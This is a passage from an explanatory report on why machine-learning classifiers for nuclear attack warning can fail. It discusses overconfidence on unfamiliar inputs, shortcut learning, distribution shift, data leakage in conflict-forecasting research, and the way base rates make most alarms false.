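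Ulmer and colleagues found similar behaviour in data that look more like a list of indicators. They trained models on hospital records to predict whether intensive-care patients would die, then multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most models became more certain of their predictions when they should have become less certain, and using their uncertainty to pick out the corrupted records worked worse than guessing. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, then showed mathematically that a single extreme input value is enough to push a ReLU classifier towards a fixed level of certainty, and that averaging several networks does not reliably solve the problem.

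In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) replaced the single best set of weights in a network's last layer with a range of plausible weights and averaged the results. For a two-category classifier, this limits confidence far from the training data to a value below 100 per cent. That limit may not be close to 50 per cent, as *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out. The method that Kristiadi and colleagues analyse also leaves the boundary between categories unchanged, so a misclassified crisis stays in the wrong category, but with lower confidence.

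Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard size, keeps the output bounded however extreme the input. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks that predict quantities, and they found the same in experiments with networks of ordinary size. However, a classifier with a bounded score can still be very confident, since even a score capped at 5 can translate to a probability of 99 per cent.

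*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across eight datasets of images and text, predictions tended to drift towards one constant answer as inputs became less familiar. This challenges the idea that networks grow ever more confident on such inputs. The constant answer was close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a classifier, that means giving each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so the output depended mainly on constants fixed during training. Inputs deliberately altered to fool the network were an exception.

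This default would have both benefits and risks for a crisis classifier. Sixty of the 600 invented cases were attack preparations, so the predicted probability of attack preparations in an extremely strange crisis would drift towards 10 per cent. With an alert threshold of 30 per cent, the model would issue no alert. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) consider the drift in some respects more dangerous than runaway confidence, because people are less likely to question a plausible, middling number. They attribute the difference between the two findings to the type of network and input. Normalisation and inputs with very many dimensions favour the drift, while simple networks with few inputs and no normalisation tend to extend their last slope, which leads to runaway confidence. A table of a few dozen indicators is probably closer to the hospital records than to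 Kang's photographs, but nobody outside government can check how a real warning model behaves.

Ordinary training has not solved the problem. Tang and colleagues tested a standard network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animals and vehicles. When given pictures of house numbers, it assigned them to one of the ten with an average confidence of 84 per cent. Their remedy, which trains the network to give low confidence on artificial in-between images, cut this to 13 per cent, close to the 10 per cent of a pure guess. On photographs of other everyday things, which look more like the training images, confidence fell only from 86 to 65 per cent. A new crisis between the same two armies, with many of the same launchers, would resemble the everyday photographs more than the house numbers.

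### The same crisis in other kinds of model

Other methods use past cases differently. Nearest-neighbour matching finds the past cases closest to the new one and counts how many were attack preparations. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether dispersal exceeds 0.5, to place the new case in a group of past cases with the same results, then gives the share of attack preparations in that group. A radial basis function network, which Hein and colleagues discuss as a contrast to ReLU networks, adds up the influence of past cases, which fades with their distance from the new one.

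Here is what each would tend to do with the two unfamiliar situations, assuming that each has learned the invented record well:

| Method | Storm during an epidemic | Inputs three times larger | Reason for the second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88% | Nearly 100% | The weighted sum keeps growing |
| Nearest-neighbour matching | 88% | 88% | The closest past cases are the same fifty |
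| Decision tree | 88% | 88% | The answers lead to the same group |
| ReLU network that extends its last slope | About 88% | Towards 0% or 100% | The outermost region has no edge |
| Network that drifts to its default | About 88% | Towards 10% | Built-in constants dominate |
| Radial basis function network | About 88% | Towards 50% | Every past case is too far away to have much influence |

All the methods give the storm almost the same probability, because its inputs exactly match those of the fifty past cases. For the larger crisis, their estimates range from near zero to near certainty. Since all the methods learned from the same 600 cases, this spread comes entirely from their built-in assumptions. The radial basis function network's estimate of 50 per cent is the closest a two-category model can get to "don't know", but it would still trigger an alert at a threshold of 0.3.

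Decision trees give steadier predictions than a sum that can grow without limit, but only because they cannot extrapolate. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the sizes of planets. For one planet, the predicted radius stayed the same for any star cooler than 4,500 K, even at temperatures below that of the coolest star in the training data. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) describes a related limit. When a forest predicts a quantity, such as next year's corn yield, the prediction always lies within the range of past outcomes. A forest trained on regional crises could not forecast a death toll higher than the worst on record.

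Nearest-neighbour matching comes closest to identifying a precedent, because users can look up the matched cases and argue about them. It also measures how far a new crisis is from those cases. The larger crisis is about 3.5 units from its nearest neighbours, which could warn users that the match is poor, but the storm's distance is zero, which gives no such warning.

Some conflict forecasting models work by matching current events to past ones. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) predicts fatalities by searching the past for similar patterns of violence in space and time, on the assumption that similar patterns lead to similar outcomes. Its tests broadly support this assumption, since the closer two patterns were, the more alike the events that followed. This also implies that distant matches are less useful for prediction, and an unprecedented crisis may have only distant matches.

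Tabular foundation models are a newer option for developers with a small table of past cases. These are neural networks already trained on huge numbers of other tables, many of them artificial. They take the labelled past cases as part of their input and need no further training. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that ensembles of decision trees still beat most neural networks designed for tables, but that tabular foundation models do best when the table is small. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), they can be understood as a soft form of nearest-neighbour matching with a learned measure of distance. If so, they too would probably treat the storm as one of the fifty. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on data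 about loans, voting and children's lead exposure, and found no inherent protection against distribution shift.

### Learning a sign that merely accompanied past attacks

A classifier can also learn to rely on a sign that happened to accompany past attacks but had nothing to do with preparing them. Researchers call this shortcut learning. An image-recognition network, for example, may rely on the background of a photograph and so label the same object differently in a different setting. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) attributes this to neural networks' tendency to learn the easiest features that give the right answers in training.

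Suppose the intelligence agency in the toy example has always ordered extra satellite coverage when the rival's units went silent, and never otherwise. The developers include this coverage as a fourth input, d. Since b and d have the same value in all 600 cases, the weight of 3 on radio silence (b) could be moved to d or split between the two in any proportion without changing any past case's score. The labels therefore can't determine how the weight should be divided. If the agency records every satellite order but misses some of the radio traffic, the satellite orders become the better predictor and training will give them more weight.

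The difference appears only when the two inputs diverge. In the first row below, the rival holds a field exercise and a shelter drill with its radios on, while the agency has ordered extra coverage because of an earthquake. In the second, the rival is preparing an attack in radio silence, but the satellites are being used elsewhere.

| Situation | All weight on radio silence | Weight split evenly | All weight on extra coverage |
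|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless drills, extra coverage (a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, d = 1) | 27% | 62% | 88% |
| Attack preparation, no extra coverage (a = 1, b = 1, c = 1, d = 0) | 88% | 62% | 27% |

With a threshold of 0.3, the model that learned the shortcut raises a false alarm in the first situation and misses the attack in the second. All three versions would have scored equally well on the past cases, including any the developers had set aside for testing. The shortcut is also circular, because extra coverage reflects the agency's own worry, and the agency would get that worry back from the classifier as if it were independent evidence about the rival.

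Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, find traces of shortcut learning in many failures of neural networks, from poor performance on new kinds of data to bias against minority groups. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, note related problems in studies of animals, education and language, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems. A leader who chooses a precedent for its superficial similarities, as Khong described, is arguably taking a shortcut too. Analysts who saw the classifier's weights might notice that one applied to their own satellite orders, but they could easily miss it in a network with millions of weights.

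### An attack by a new route

Suppose the rival plans to strike with submarines already on patrol or the orbital weapons Hays discusses. Its mobile launchers stay in their garrison, their crews chat on the radio as usual, and the leaders appear at a public ceremony. All three inputs are 0, and the original toy model gives a 0.25 per cent probability of attack preparation.

That number amounts to 99.75 per cent confidence that nothing is wrong, which is higher than the model's confidence in the storm alarm. The confidence comes from the constant of −6, which training pushed that low because almost all the quiet cases in the record were harmless. The model therefore treats the absence of familiar signs as strong evidence of safety. But their absence is very weak evidence against an attack that does not need those signs.

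The classifier raised an alarm for the harmless storm because the inputs matched those of past attacks, and it missed the submarine attack because the inputs matched those of past quiet days. Moving the threshold could correct either mistake only by causing unacceptable errors in other cases. To prevent the storm alarm, the operators would have to set the threshold above 0.88, and they would then miss all 44 attack preparations with the same inputs. To catch the submarine attack, they would have to set it below 0.0025, and the alarm would go off every quiet day.

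Computer security offers a parallel in the zero-day attack, which exploits a weakness that the defenders do not know about. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) found that real examples, including Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, often look statistically normal. Software that searches for unusual behaviour can therefore miss them, and the study recommends putting more effort into finding the weaknesses themselves. The equivalent for strategic warning would be to ask how a rival could attack without moving its launchers, a question that does not depend on past cases. The study also found that most zero-day attacks eventually follow familiar patterns once the attacker is inside. A surprise strike might do the same, but if the first familiar sign is the heat of a rocket motor, it is too late for strategic warning and only tactical warning is possible.

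## Why accuracy on past conflicts does not carry over to new ones

Developers usually test a classifier by holding back some past cases during training and counting how many it labels correctly. A good result shows that the model can handle more cases like the ones it learned from. But the next crisis will involve different leaders and weapons, and perhaps a rival that has changed its habits. Because real warning systems are secret, most of the evidence on how models perform after such changes comes from the related fields of computer security and civil war forecasting.

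### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Crisis example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each combination of indicators appears | How likely an attack is, given those indicators | A rival moves half its missiles from trucks to submarines, so busy ports and quiet garrisons become a common combination |
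| Label shift | How often each outcome occurs | What each outcome looks like | A border dispute turns bitter and the rival prepares attacks five times as often, in the same way as before |
| Concept drift, or posterior drift | How likely an attack is, given the same indicators | Possibly everything else | The rival learns that satellites can find its launchers, and now disperses them out of fear |

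Under covariate shift, most of the cases a classifier meets are of kinds that were rare in its training data, though it may still do well if the pattern it learned holds for them. Under label shift, the invented classifier's scores would all be too low, because the constant b reflects the old, lower frequency of attacks. Raising b by the right amount would correct a logistic regression, if anyone knew the new frequency. Concept drift does more damage because it makes the weights wrong, and adding cases from the old period only produces more precise estimates of those wrong weights.

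Real shifts rarely fit a single row of the table. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of an epidemic, which makes a disease more common while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. They call the assumptions behind covariate and label shift unverifiable and often unrealistic. They also note that many shifts are harmless. In crisis warning, for example, a rival might repaint its launchers without affecting a classifier that only counts them.

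Their own method therefore tracks errors instead of inputs. It compares a model's error rate in use with its error rate in testing, and warns when the evidence shows a rise beyond a chosen tolerance. It also caps the probability of ever issuing a warning when no harmful shift has occurred. But it needs the true labels for at least some of the model's predictions after it makes them. A crisis classifier would collect plenty of these labels in peacetime, nearly all of them "no attack". The method could therefore go years without issuing a warning, and the first evidence of a harmful shift might come only when an attack occurs.

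### What a mathematical guarantee would require

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how large a classifier's error can become when it moves from one setting to another. If S stands for past crises, T for new ones and h for the classifier, their result is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

A classifier's error rate on new crises, ε_T, is at most the sum of three quantities. The first is its error rate on past crises, ε_S. The second is half of d, which measures how much the indicators differ between the two periods, counting only differences that could make two rules of the classifier's type disagree more often in one period than in the other. The third, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule of that type could achieve across both periods.

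Developers can estimate d by training a second classifier to tell old observations from new ones. The value of d is close to 0 if this classifier does no better than guessing, and 2 if it separates them perfectly. When d is 2, the formula allows the original classifier to be wrong about every new crisis.

Developers can measure ε_S in advance, though only as accurately as they can label past cases. They cannot estimate d until the new crisis has produced observations, but these need no labels. Measuring λ requires labels from the new crisis, which become available when it is over.

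Suppose that in ten of 100 past episodes a rival quietly dispersed its launchers, each time to prepare an attack, and that the other 90 episodes were harmless and involved no quiet dispersal. The rule "quiet dispersal means attack" makes no mistakes on these episodes, so ε_S is zero. In the next 100 episodes the rival again disperses quietly ten times, but each time out of fear. The indicators look the same as before, so d is also zero. Yet any rule based on them must be wrong about quiet dispersal in one period or the other, which makes λ 10 per cent. The classifier's error in the new period is also 10 per cent because all ten of its alarms are false, and nothing measurable beforehand would have revealed the problem.

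Even d is hard to pin down with few cases. When developers estimate it from samples, the bound gains a further term:

4 × √((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of observations from each period, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v measures how flexible the type of rule is. A weighted sum of three indicators has a v of 4. With 600 observations from each period and a δ of 5 per cent, the term is about 1.27, so the bound on the error rate exceeds 100 per cent even before the other terms are added. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 170,000 observations from each period. Such bounds are deliberately cautious and actual errors are often far smaller, so the classifier may still work, but its users would need a reason other than this bound to trust it.

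Ben-David and colleagues expected the change in meaning to be small in practice. They had in mind tasks such as adapting a spam filter to a new user, who will mostly agree with earlier users about what counts as spam. A government that wants to surprise its rival has good reason to make familiar signs mean something different. Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) presents a related bound with one term for covariate shift and another for posterior drift. The second term also depends on how outcomes follow from inputs in the new period.

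### How RAND measured the ageing of data

In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, one volume of a RAND study for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) examined software that detects network intrusions and identifies malware. Computer security suits such a study because attackers keep changing their methods and leave behind many examples with known dates. They found distribution shift in both the intrusion and the malware data, and concluded that it can significantly limit how well the software works.

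They recommend that anyone using AI for cybersecurity run dataset segmentation tests. Developers divide the data by date, train a model on an early segment and test it on later ones. The rate at which accuracy falls as the gap widens is the data decay rate, which developers can use to estimate the system's shelf life before it needs complete retraining. For example, if a malware detector starts at 95 per cent accuracy and loses one percentage point a month, and its owners need at least 89 per cent, its shelf life is about six months.

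Steier and colleagues also recommend standard statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which, as VentureBeat's *Five signs data drift is already undermining your security models* explains, checks whether two datasets differ significantly. For a single indicator, the test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of observations at or below x. If ten or fewer launchers were out of garrison in 80 per cent of last year's weeks but in only 50 per cent of this year's, D is at least 0.3. With 52 independent weekly counts from each year, a gap above about 0.27 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty, so this one would count as a shift. With only five observations on each side, which may be all that the early days of a crisis provide, a shift would register only if every value in one sample exceeded every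 value in the other. The test also doesn't use outcomes, so it would not detect the problem in the example of the ten fearful dispersals.

Retraining on recent data is the obvious remedy, but it has a cost. As Steier and colleagues observe, if data must be recent to be useful, less of it is available for training, and this limits how well the model can perform. Ben-David and colleagues treat the problem as a choice of weight, α, in the quantity that training tries to minimise:

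α × (error on new cases) + (1 − α) × (error on old cases)

The best α depends on how many labelled cases each period supplies and how far apart the periods are. In the experiments on judging whether a text expressed approval, intermediate weights did better than using only one source or weighting every case equally. When a crisis classifier is applied to a situation with no labelled precedent, α can only be zero.

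Even in computer security, where new labels arrive constantly, retraining only partly solves the problem. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examined Android malware detectors and found that they became less accurate, and less resistant to deliberately altered inputs, as the gap between training and test dates grew. Retraining on a growing dataset reduced the loss of resistance but did not eliminate it. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* left one family of network attacks at a time out of training. Detection suffered most for the family hardest to distinguish from ordinary traffic, much as the toy classifier missed a submarine attack that resembled a quiet day. Recalibrating the scores helped but required labelled examples from the changed environment.

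A segmentation test on nuclear crises would have little data. Dividing 20 crises over more than half a century by decade leaves about four in each segment, so one disputed label could change how fast accuracy appears to decay. Using only recent crises would leave even fewer cases, but including the older ones would add signs from the 1950s that may no longer mean the same thing.

### A model that peaked during its own test

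The Political Instability Task Force, a group of scholars funded by the CIA, produced one of the best-known conflict forecasting models. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) tried to predict two years ahead which stable countries would suffer a civil war, the collapse of a democracy or a similar upheaval. They identified 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003, 117 of which had usable data from two years earlier. They matched each of these 117 with three countries from the same region that were stable at the time, and used a form of logistic regression to find how the two groups differed.

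The model used only four variables: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. The odds of instability were more than 30 times as high in partial democracies split by bitter factions as in full autocracies. The model correctly classified over 80 per cent of the countries that became unstable and over 80 per cent of those that did not, and a neural network did not do substantially better.

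The team then tested how well the model would have served an analyst from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they re-estimated the weights using only earlier data and ranked countries by risk. Of the 21 upheavals that followed, 18 occurred in countries ranked in the top fifth. The top fifth also included 233 cases in which a country stayed stable, so only about one warning in fourteen was correct, but this was still an impressive result for a list of places to watch.

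In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) reassessed the model and found that its predictive power had varied substantially over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the decade of the original test, and was relatively poor in the more recent period. They found that the Arab uprisings did not fully explain the decline, even though these took place in autocracies and the model had rated full autocracies among the safest regimes. They also found similar problems in two other forecasting models, one of which Chenoweth had helped to build, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. This is concept drift, and having only four variables did not protect the model from it.

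Part of the peak may come from how Goldstone and colleagues built their test. They re-estimated the weights without future data, but they had already chosen the four variables after looking at cases up to 2003. An analyst in 1995 could not have known which variables would prove useful. In the team's defence, three of four upheavals they later added to their list also fell in the top fifth.

### Tests that contain part of the answer

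Data leakage occurs when a model is trained or tested with information that would not be available in real use. Like distribution shift, it can make a model less accurate in use than its test results indicated. A model affected by distribution shift was accurate until conditions changed, whereas leakage inflates the test results themselves, so the model never had the accuracy they showed.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found published reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. They then reviewed research on civil-war prediction, where scholars believed that complex machine-learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression. Four papers in leading political science journals had made that claim, and leakage invalidated the main finding of all four.

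Three of the errors involved missing data. Records from poor and war-torn countries have many gaps, which researchers fill with estimates based on the rest of the dataset. One team filled the gaps in its training and test cases together, so information could pass between the two sets. Two others incorrectly reused a dataset whose gaps had already been filled. The fourth team gave its model stand-ins for civil war itself as inputs, and the model achieved nearly perfect accuracy. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

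Tests of a crisis classifier could overstate how well it would handle a new crisis. If a developer randomly split the 18,783 events in the ICBe dataset between training and testing, events from the same crisis would appear in both sets, and the model could score well by recognising crises it had already seen. Keeping all events from a crisis in the same set would prevent this, and testing only on crises later than those used for training would come closer to real use. The inputs could also inflate the score. If the training data for an old crisis show the defender's forces on full alert, and the defender raised the alert because it had discovered the attack, the model will learn to predict attacks from signs that the defender already knows about them.

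Kapoor and Narayanan found none of the civil-war errors by reading the papers alone. They propose that developers fill out a "model info sheet" giving specific arguments that each type of leakage is absent. A government could require a contractor to provide this sheet.

### Outbreaks after a long peace

A test without leakage can still overstate a model's accuracy if most of its cases are easy. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, separated the easy cases from the difficult ones. They counted any month with a death from armed conflict as a month of conflict, which gave them 2,112 outbreaks in over 190 countries. The chance that violence resumes the next month is close to 40 per cent right after it ends, and about 0.2 per cent after ten years of peace. Almost nine in ten outbreaks come within two years of the previous conflict.

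One random forest was trained on three facts about a country's history: the time since its last month of conflict, since its last month with 50 deaths and since its last month with 500. A second was trained on the topics of more than four million newspaper articles, and a third on both sources. Each month from February 2005 to August 2020, the models forecast the next month using only information available by then.

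Each score below is an AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen month just before an outbreak than to a randomly chosen month that did not precede one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information used | All cases | Countries at peace for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

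For countries long at peace, the model based on history did no better than guessing, within the margin of error. It scored 0.92 overall by predicting that recent wars would restart, which they tend to do. A buyer who saw only the overall score would not know about this weakness in the places where a warning would be most surprising. A strategic-warning model could have the same problem if most of its test cases came from a few rivals that clash repeatedly.

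The news results are the best evidence here that some accuracy can carry over to new conflicts. Patterns from outbreaks in some places and years helped to rank the risks in other places without violence for a decade. Stories about terrorism were nearly twice as common before such outbreaks as in peaceful months, while stories about trade and the economy became rarer. The model also had some skill a year ahead, with an AUC of 0.73 for the difficult cases. But an AUC measures only ranking, and when the monthly risk is 0.2 per cent, even a good ranking can produce mostly false alarms. A government secretly preparing a missile strike may also leave fewer signs in the news than a country sliding into civil war.

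People who use such models have reached a similar view. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) describes two leading systems in operational use. CAST, from the non-profit ACLED, forecasts organised political violence up to six months ahead, and its users include UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry. VIEWS, whose competition for conflict models was discussed earlier, is also a standing forecasting system led from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the European Union's diplomatic service have adopted it.

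ACLED's chief data scientist, Katayoun Kishi, told The Economist that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict, and that CAST works well where good data exist. CAST correctly forecast that the Brazilian state of Ceará would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. This is a single example, from a state where criminal factions had already been fighting.

Corrado Scognamillo, who works in the UNDP's crisis-risk unit, said that his team finds only three public models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only once a conflict has begun. He considers all models unreliable for predicting the onset of a new conflict because, he says, the data often miss what sets off a crisis. For instance, a change in how people perceive inequality may matter more than growing inequality itself. The same measured inequality may then indicate a different risk of conflict than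 it did in the past.

Scognamillo's assessment is one experienced user's judgement, not a controlled evaluation, but it is more consistent with Mueller and Rauh's figures than it may appear. A model can rank peaceful countries by risk of conflict better than chance and still be too unreliable for an official who must decide where to send staff next month.

People also fail to foresee new conflicts. Murphy, Sharpe and Huang (2024), in *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting*, recall that Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, won the Nobel Peace Prize after making peace with Eritrea. In November 2020 he sent troops into the Tigray region, and the war that followed surprised most of the outside world. Murphy, Sharpe and Huang think forecasting models could help analysts by pointing to conflicts that nobody expects, if the data improve and users can see why a model gave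 its answer.

### Forecasts before the wars in Ukraine and Iran

After a major war, it's easy to find someone who predicted it. So a fair test needs a dated forecast, issued before the outcome, that gives a probability and a deadline. It also needs the forecasts that the same system got wrong. Public evidence on the two most relevant recent wars mostly doesn't meet this standard.

RAND's *Helping Defense Planners Make More Informed Forecasts* describes a model that RAND built for US Army planners. The model learned from historical patterns of war and from factors such as military strength, trade and territorial disputes, and it projected the number of conflicts out to 2040. Its baseline projection was that the level of war between states would remain stable. RAND completed the model in February 2019, three years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Security review delayed its release,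 and final approval came in April 2022, after the invasion had begun.

The invasion does not show that the projection was wrong, because a stable number of wars could include one in Ukraine, and RAND labelled the baseline a "no surprises" future in which current trends and alliances continued. Users could choose other assumptions, such as an isolationist United States, under which the model projected more wars between states. But a planner could not have learned from the baseline where the next war would start, or that it would involve a nuclear power, so even a correct forecast of the total would have been little help with strategic warning.

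Rhombus Power reportedly predicted the same invasion, which is closer to what a warning agency wants but harder to assess. Balakrishnan and colleagues relayed this claim in 2025, three years after the invasion. To judge it, readers would need the original probability, the date the company issued it, and a list of the other attacks the company predicted at the time. Without these, they can't tell whether the system was skilled or warned so often that it was eventually right.

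In February 2026 RAND completed a newer system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF). During an uneasy truce between the United States and Iran, The Economist asked RAND to use it to forecast whether a popular uprising was coming in Iran. ISF estimated a 20 per cent chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year, which was higher than many experts would have given. The magazine published the estimate on 14 May.

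This forecast has a date, a probability and a deadline, but it concerned what might follow the fighting, so it is not evidence that ISF could have foreseen the war. ISF made it without classified intelligence, and its inputs and outputs had not received the vetting that is customary for government clients. Anthony Vassalo, RAND's head of prediction technology, called ISF "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have long sought, but a single forecast cannot support or refute that description. If ISF is well calibrated, about one in five of the events it gives a 20 per cent chance should happen, and checking this would take dozens of such forecasts.

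Brookings' *Uncomfortable ground truths* warns that national security leaders may rely too heavily on predictions of human behaviour without understanding the limits of the systems that make them. Forecasts can also change what they predict. Scognamillo fears that some regimes would respond to a forecast of unrest by cracking down early. A model trained before officials and rebels began reading its forecasts would then have to predict behaviour that those forecasts had helped to create.

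### Why civil wars are an imperfect guide to nuclear crises

Forecasting civil war is a different task from judging whether missile launchers in a forest are there for an exercise or an attack. Goldstone and colleagues looked for countries whose institutions and living conditions made upheaval likely within two years. Infant mortality hardly changes in a week, so it cannot help an analyst tell whether an attack is days away. Thousands of fighters and officials may shape the course of a civil war, but a small group of leaders can order a nuclear strike and keep the plan secret.

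Conflict history, the strongest predictor of civil war, is also missing, because no two nuclear powers have had a nuclear exchange that could restart. In Mueller and Rauh's terms, every possible nuclear attack is a difficult case. Their news model could learn from outbreaks in other countries, but a model of nuclear attack would have no comparable outbreaks to learn from.

Records of political violence also contain errors that would matter more in a nuclear crisis. Murphy and colleagues describe how ICEWS, a dataset that software compiles from news reports, classified 25 events between the United States and Iran in June 2019 as comparable in severity to nuclear war, although most were exchanges of hostile statements. Another automated dataset, Phoenix, listed a US-Zimbabwean clash that came from a news story about a hippo attack at Victoria Falls. Human choices can distort the record just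 as badly. For Mexico in 2021, ACLED counted 6,739 civilian deaths and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program only 28, because Uppsala leaves out killings by unnamed armed groups. Averaging over many events may reduce the effect of such errors on a country's monthly risk score, but in a confrontation between two nuclear states, a handful of misread threats could dominate the inputs.

The comparison with civil-war models doesn't prove that a nuclear crisis classifier must do worse. Nuclear forces are small, physically distinctive and under constant observation, and they follow standard procedures. Preparing a large missile force usually means moving vehicles, crews and warheads, whereas rebels can start a war with rifles that nobody has counted. These movements could be more informative than any national statistics, but only while the rival keeps to the same procedures.

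## Rare attacks, false alarms and what testing can show

Even if a rival's procedures are so regular that a classifier recognises 99 of every 100 attack preparations, most of its alarms could still be false. The share that are false depends on how rare attacks are and how often the classifier raises an alarm when no attack is being prepared. That false-alarm rate can rise sharply in a crisis.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

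Call any day on which the rival is preparing an attack an attack day. The base rate, b, is the share of all days that are attack days. The detection rate, s, is the share of attack days on which the classifier raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless days on which it does so. True alarms then occur on b × s of all days, and false alarms on (1 − b) × f. Dividing true alarms by all alarms gives the probability that an alarm is real:

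P(attack | alarm) = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, which doctors also use to work out how likely a patient with a positive test is to be ill.

Suppose, for illustration, that the base rate is one attack day in a million, or one in about 2,700 years, and that a classifier has a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Over a hundred million days, there would be 100 attack days, 99 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. Now suppose a crisis raises the base rate to one day in a thousand.

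| Situation | Days | Attack days | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, f = 0.1% | 100,000,000 | 100 | 99 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Crisis, f = 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | 99 | About 100 | 50% |
| Crisis, f = 5% | 100,000 | 100 | 99 | About 5,000 | 2% |

An alarm is far more believable in a crisis, but only if false alarms stay as rare as they were in peacetime. If unfamiliar inputs push the false-alarm rate f up to 5 per cent, 98 alarms in 100 are false. An operator who relied on the peacetime rate would treat each alarm as an even chance of attack.

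Bayes' rule can also be written with odds:

odds of attack after an alarm = odds before × (s / f)

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 when the false-alarm rate f is 0.1 per cent, and by about 20 when f is 5 per cent. Perfect detection would raise either multiplier by only 1 per cent, and halving the detection rate s would halve it. The false-alarm rate matters more because it can change by a factor of fifty or more, while s is already close to its maximum. A twentyfold increase is still useful, because a 2 per cent chance of attack is enough to justify redirecting a satellite, though not launching a missile.

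### Why peacetime tests miss the change

Governments also disperse their launchers out of fear, so a harmless day in a crisis can look like preparation for an attack. Peacetime tests include few such days. Suppose a developer runs a classifier daily for ten years, and only four of those days fall in a crisis. With a false-alarm rate (f) of 0.1 per cent in peacetime, the classifier would raise three or four false alarms on the quiet days. Even if f were 5 per cent in a crisis, there would be an 81 per cent chance of no false alarms on those four days, so the developer would probably see nothing unusual.

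Software engineers met this problem long before anyone proposed crisis classifiers. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) points out that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment. Test results predict its performance in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs it will meet. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so they could not convert a failure rate from one environment to another. Later research on distribution shift, including the bound from Ben-David and colleagues, has not solved this problem.

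### What a clean record can prove

A classifier that has never raised a false alarm may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If the daily rate is f and days are independent, the probability of n days without a false alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−nf). This falls to 5 per cent when nf is about 3. After n such days, an analyst can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that f is at most about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

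| False-alarm rate to rule out | Clean days needed | Time at one test a day |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 60 | 2 months |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 8 years |
| Above one in a million | 3,000,000 | 8,200 years |

If one day in a million is an attack day, the false-alarm rate f must also be about one in a million for even half of peacetime alarms to be real.

Only crisis days can be used to estimate f during a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, note that American forces were on heightened alert for 30 days during the Cuban missile crisis, and take one such crisis in 50 years as the most likely rate. Showing that f stays below 0.1 per cent in such crises would take 100 of them, or about 5,000 years. This estimate is optimistic because days in the same crisis are not independent. If launchers stay in the forest for three weeks,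 the classifier receives nearly the same inputs on 21 days.

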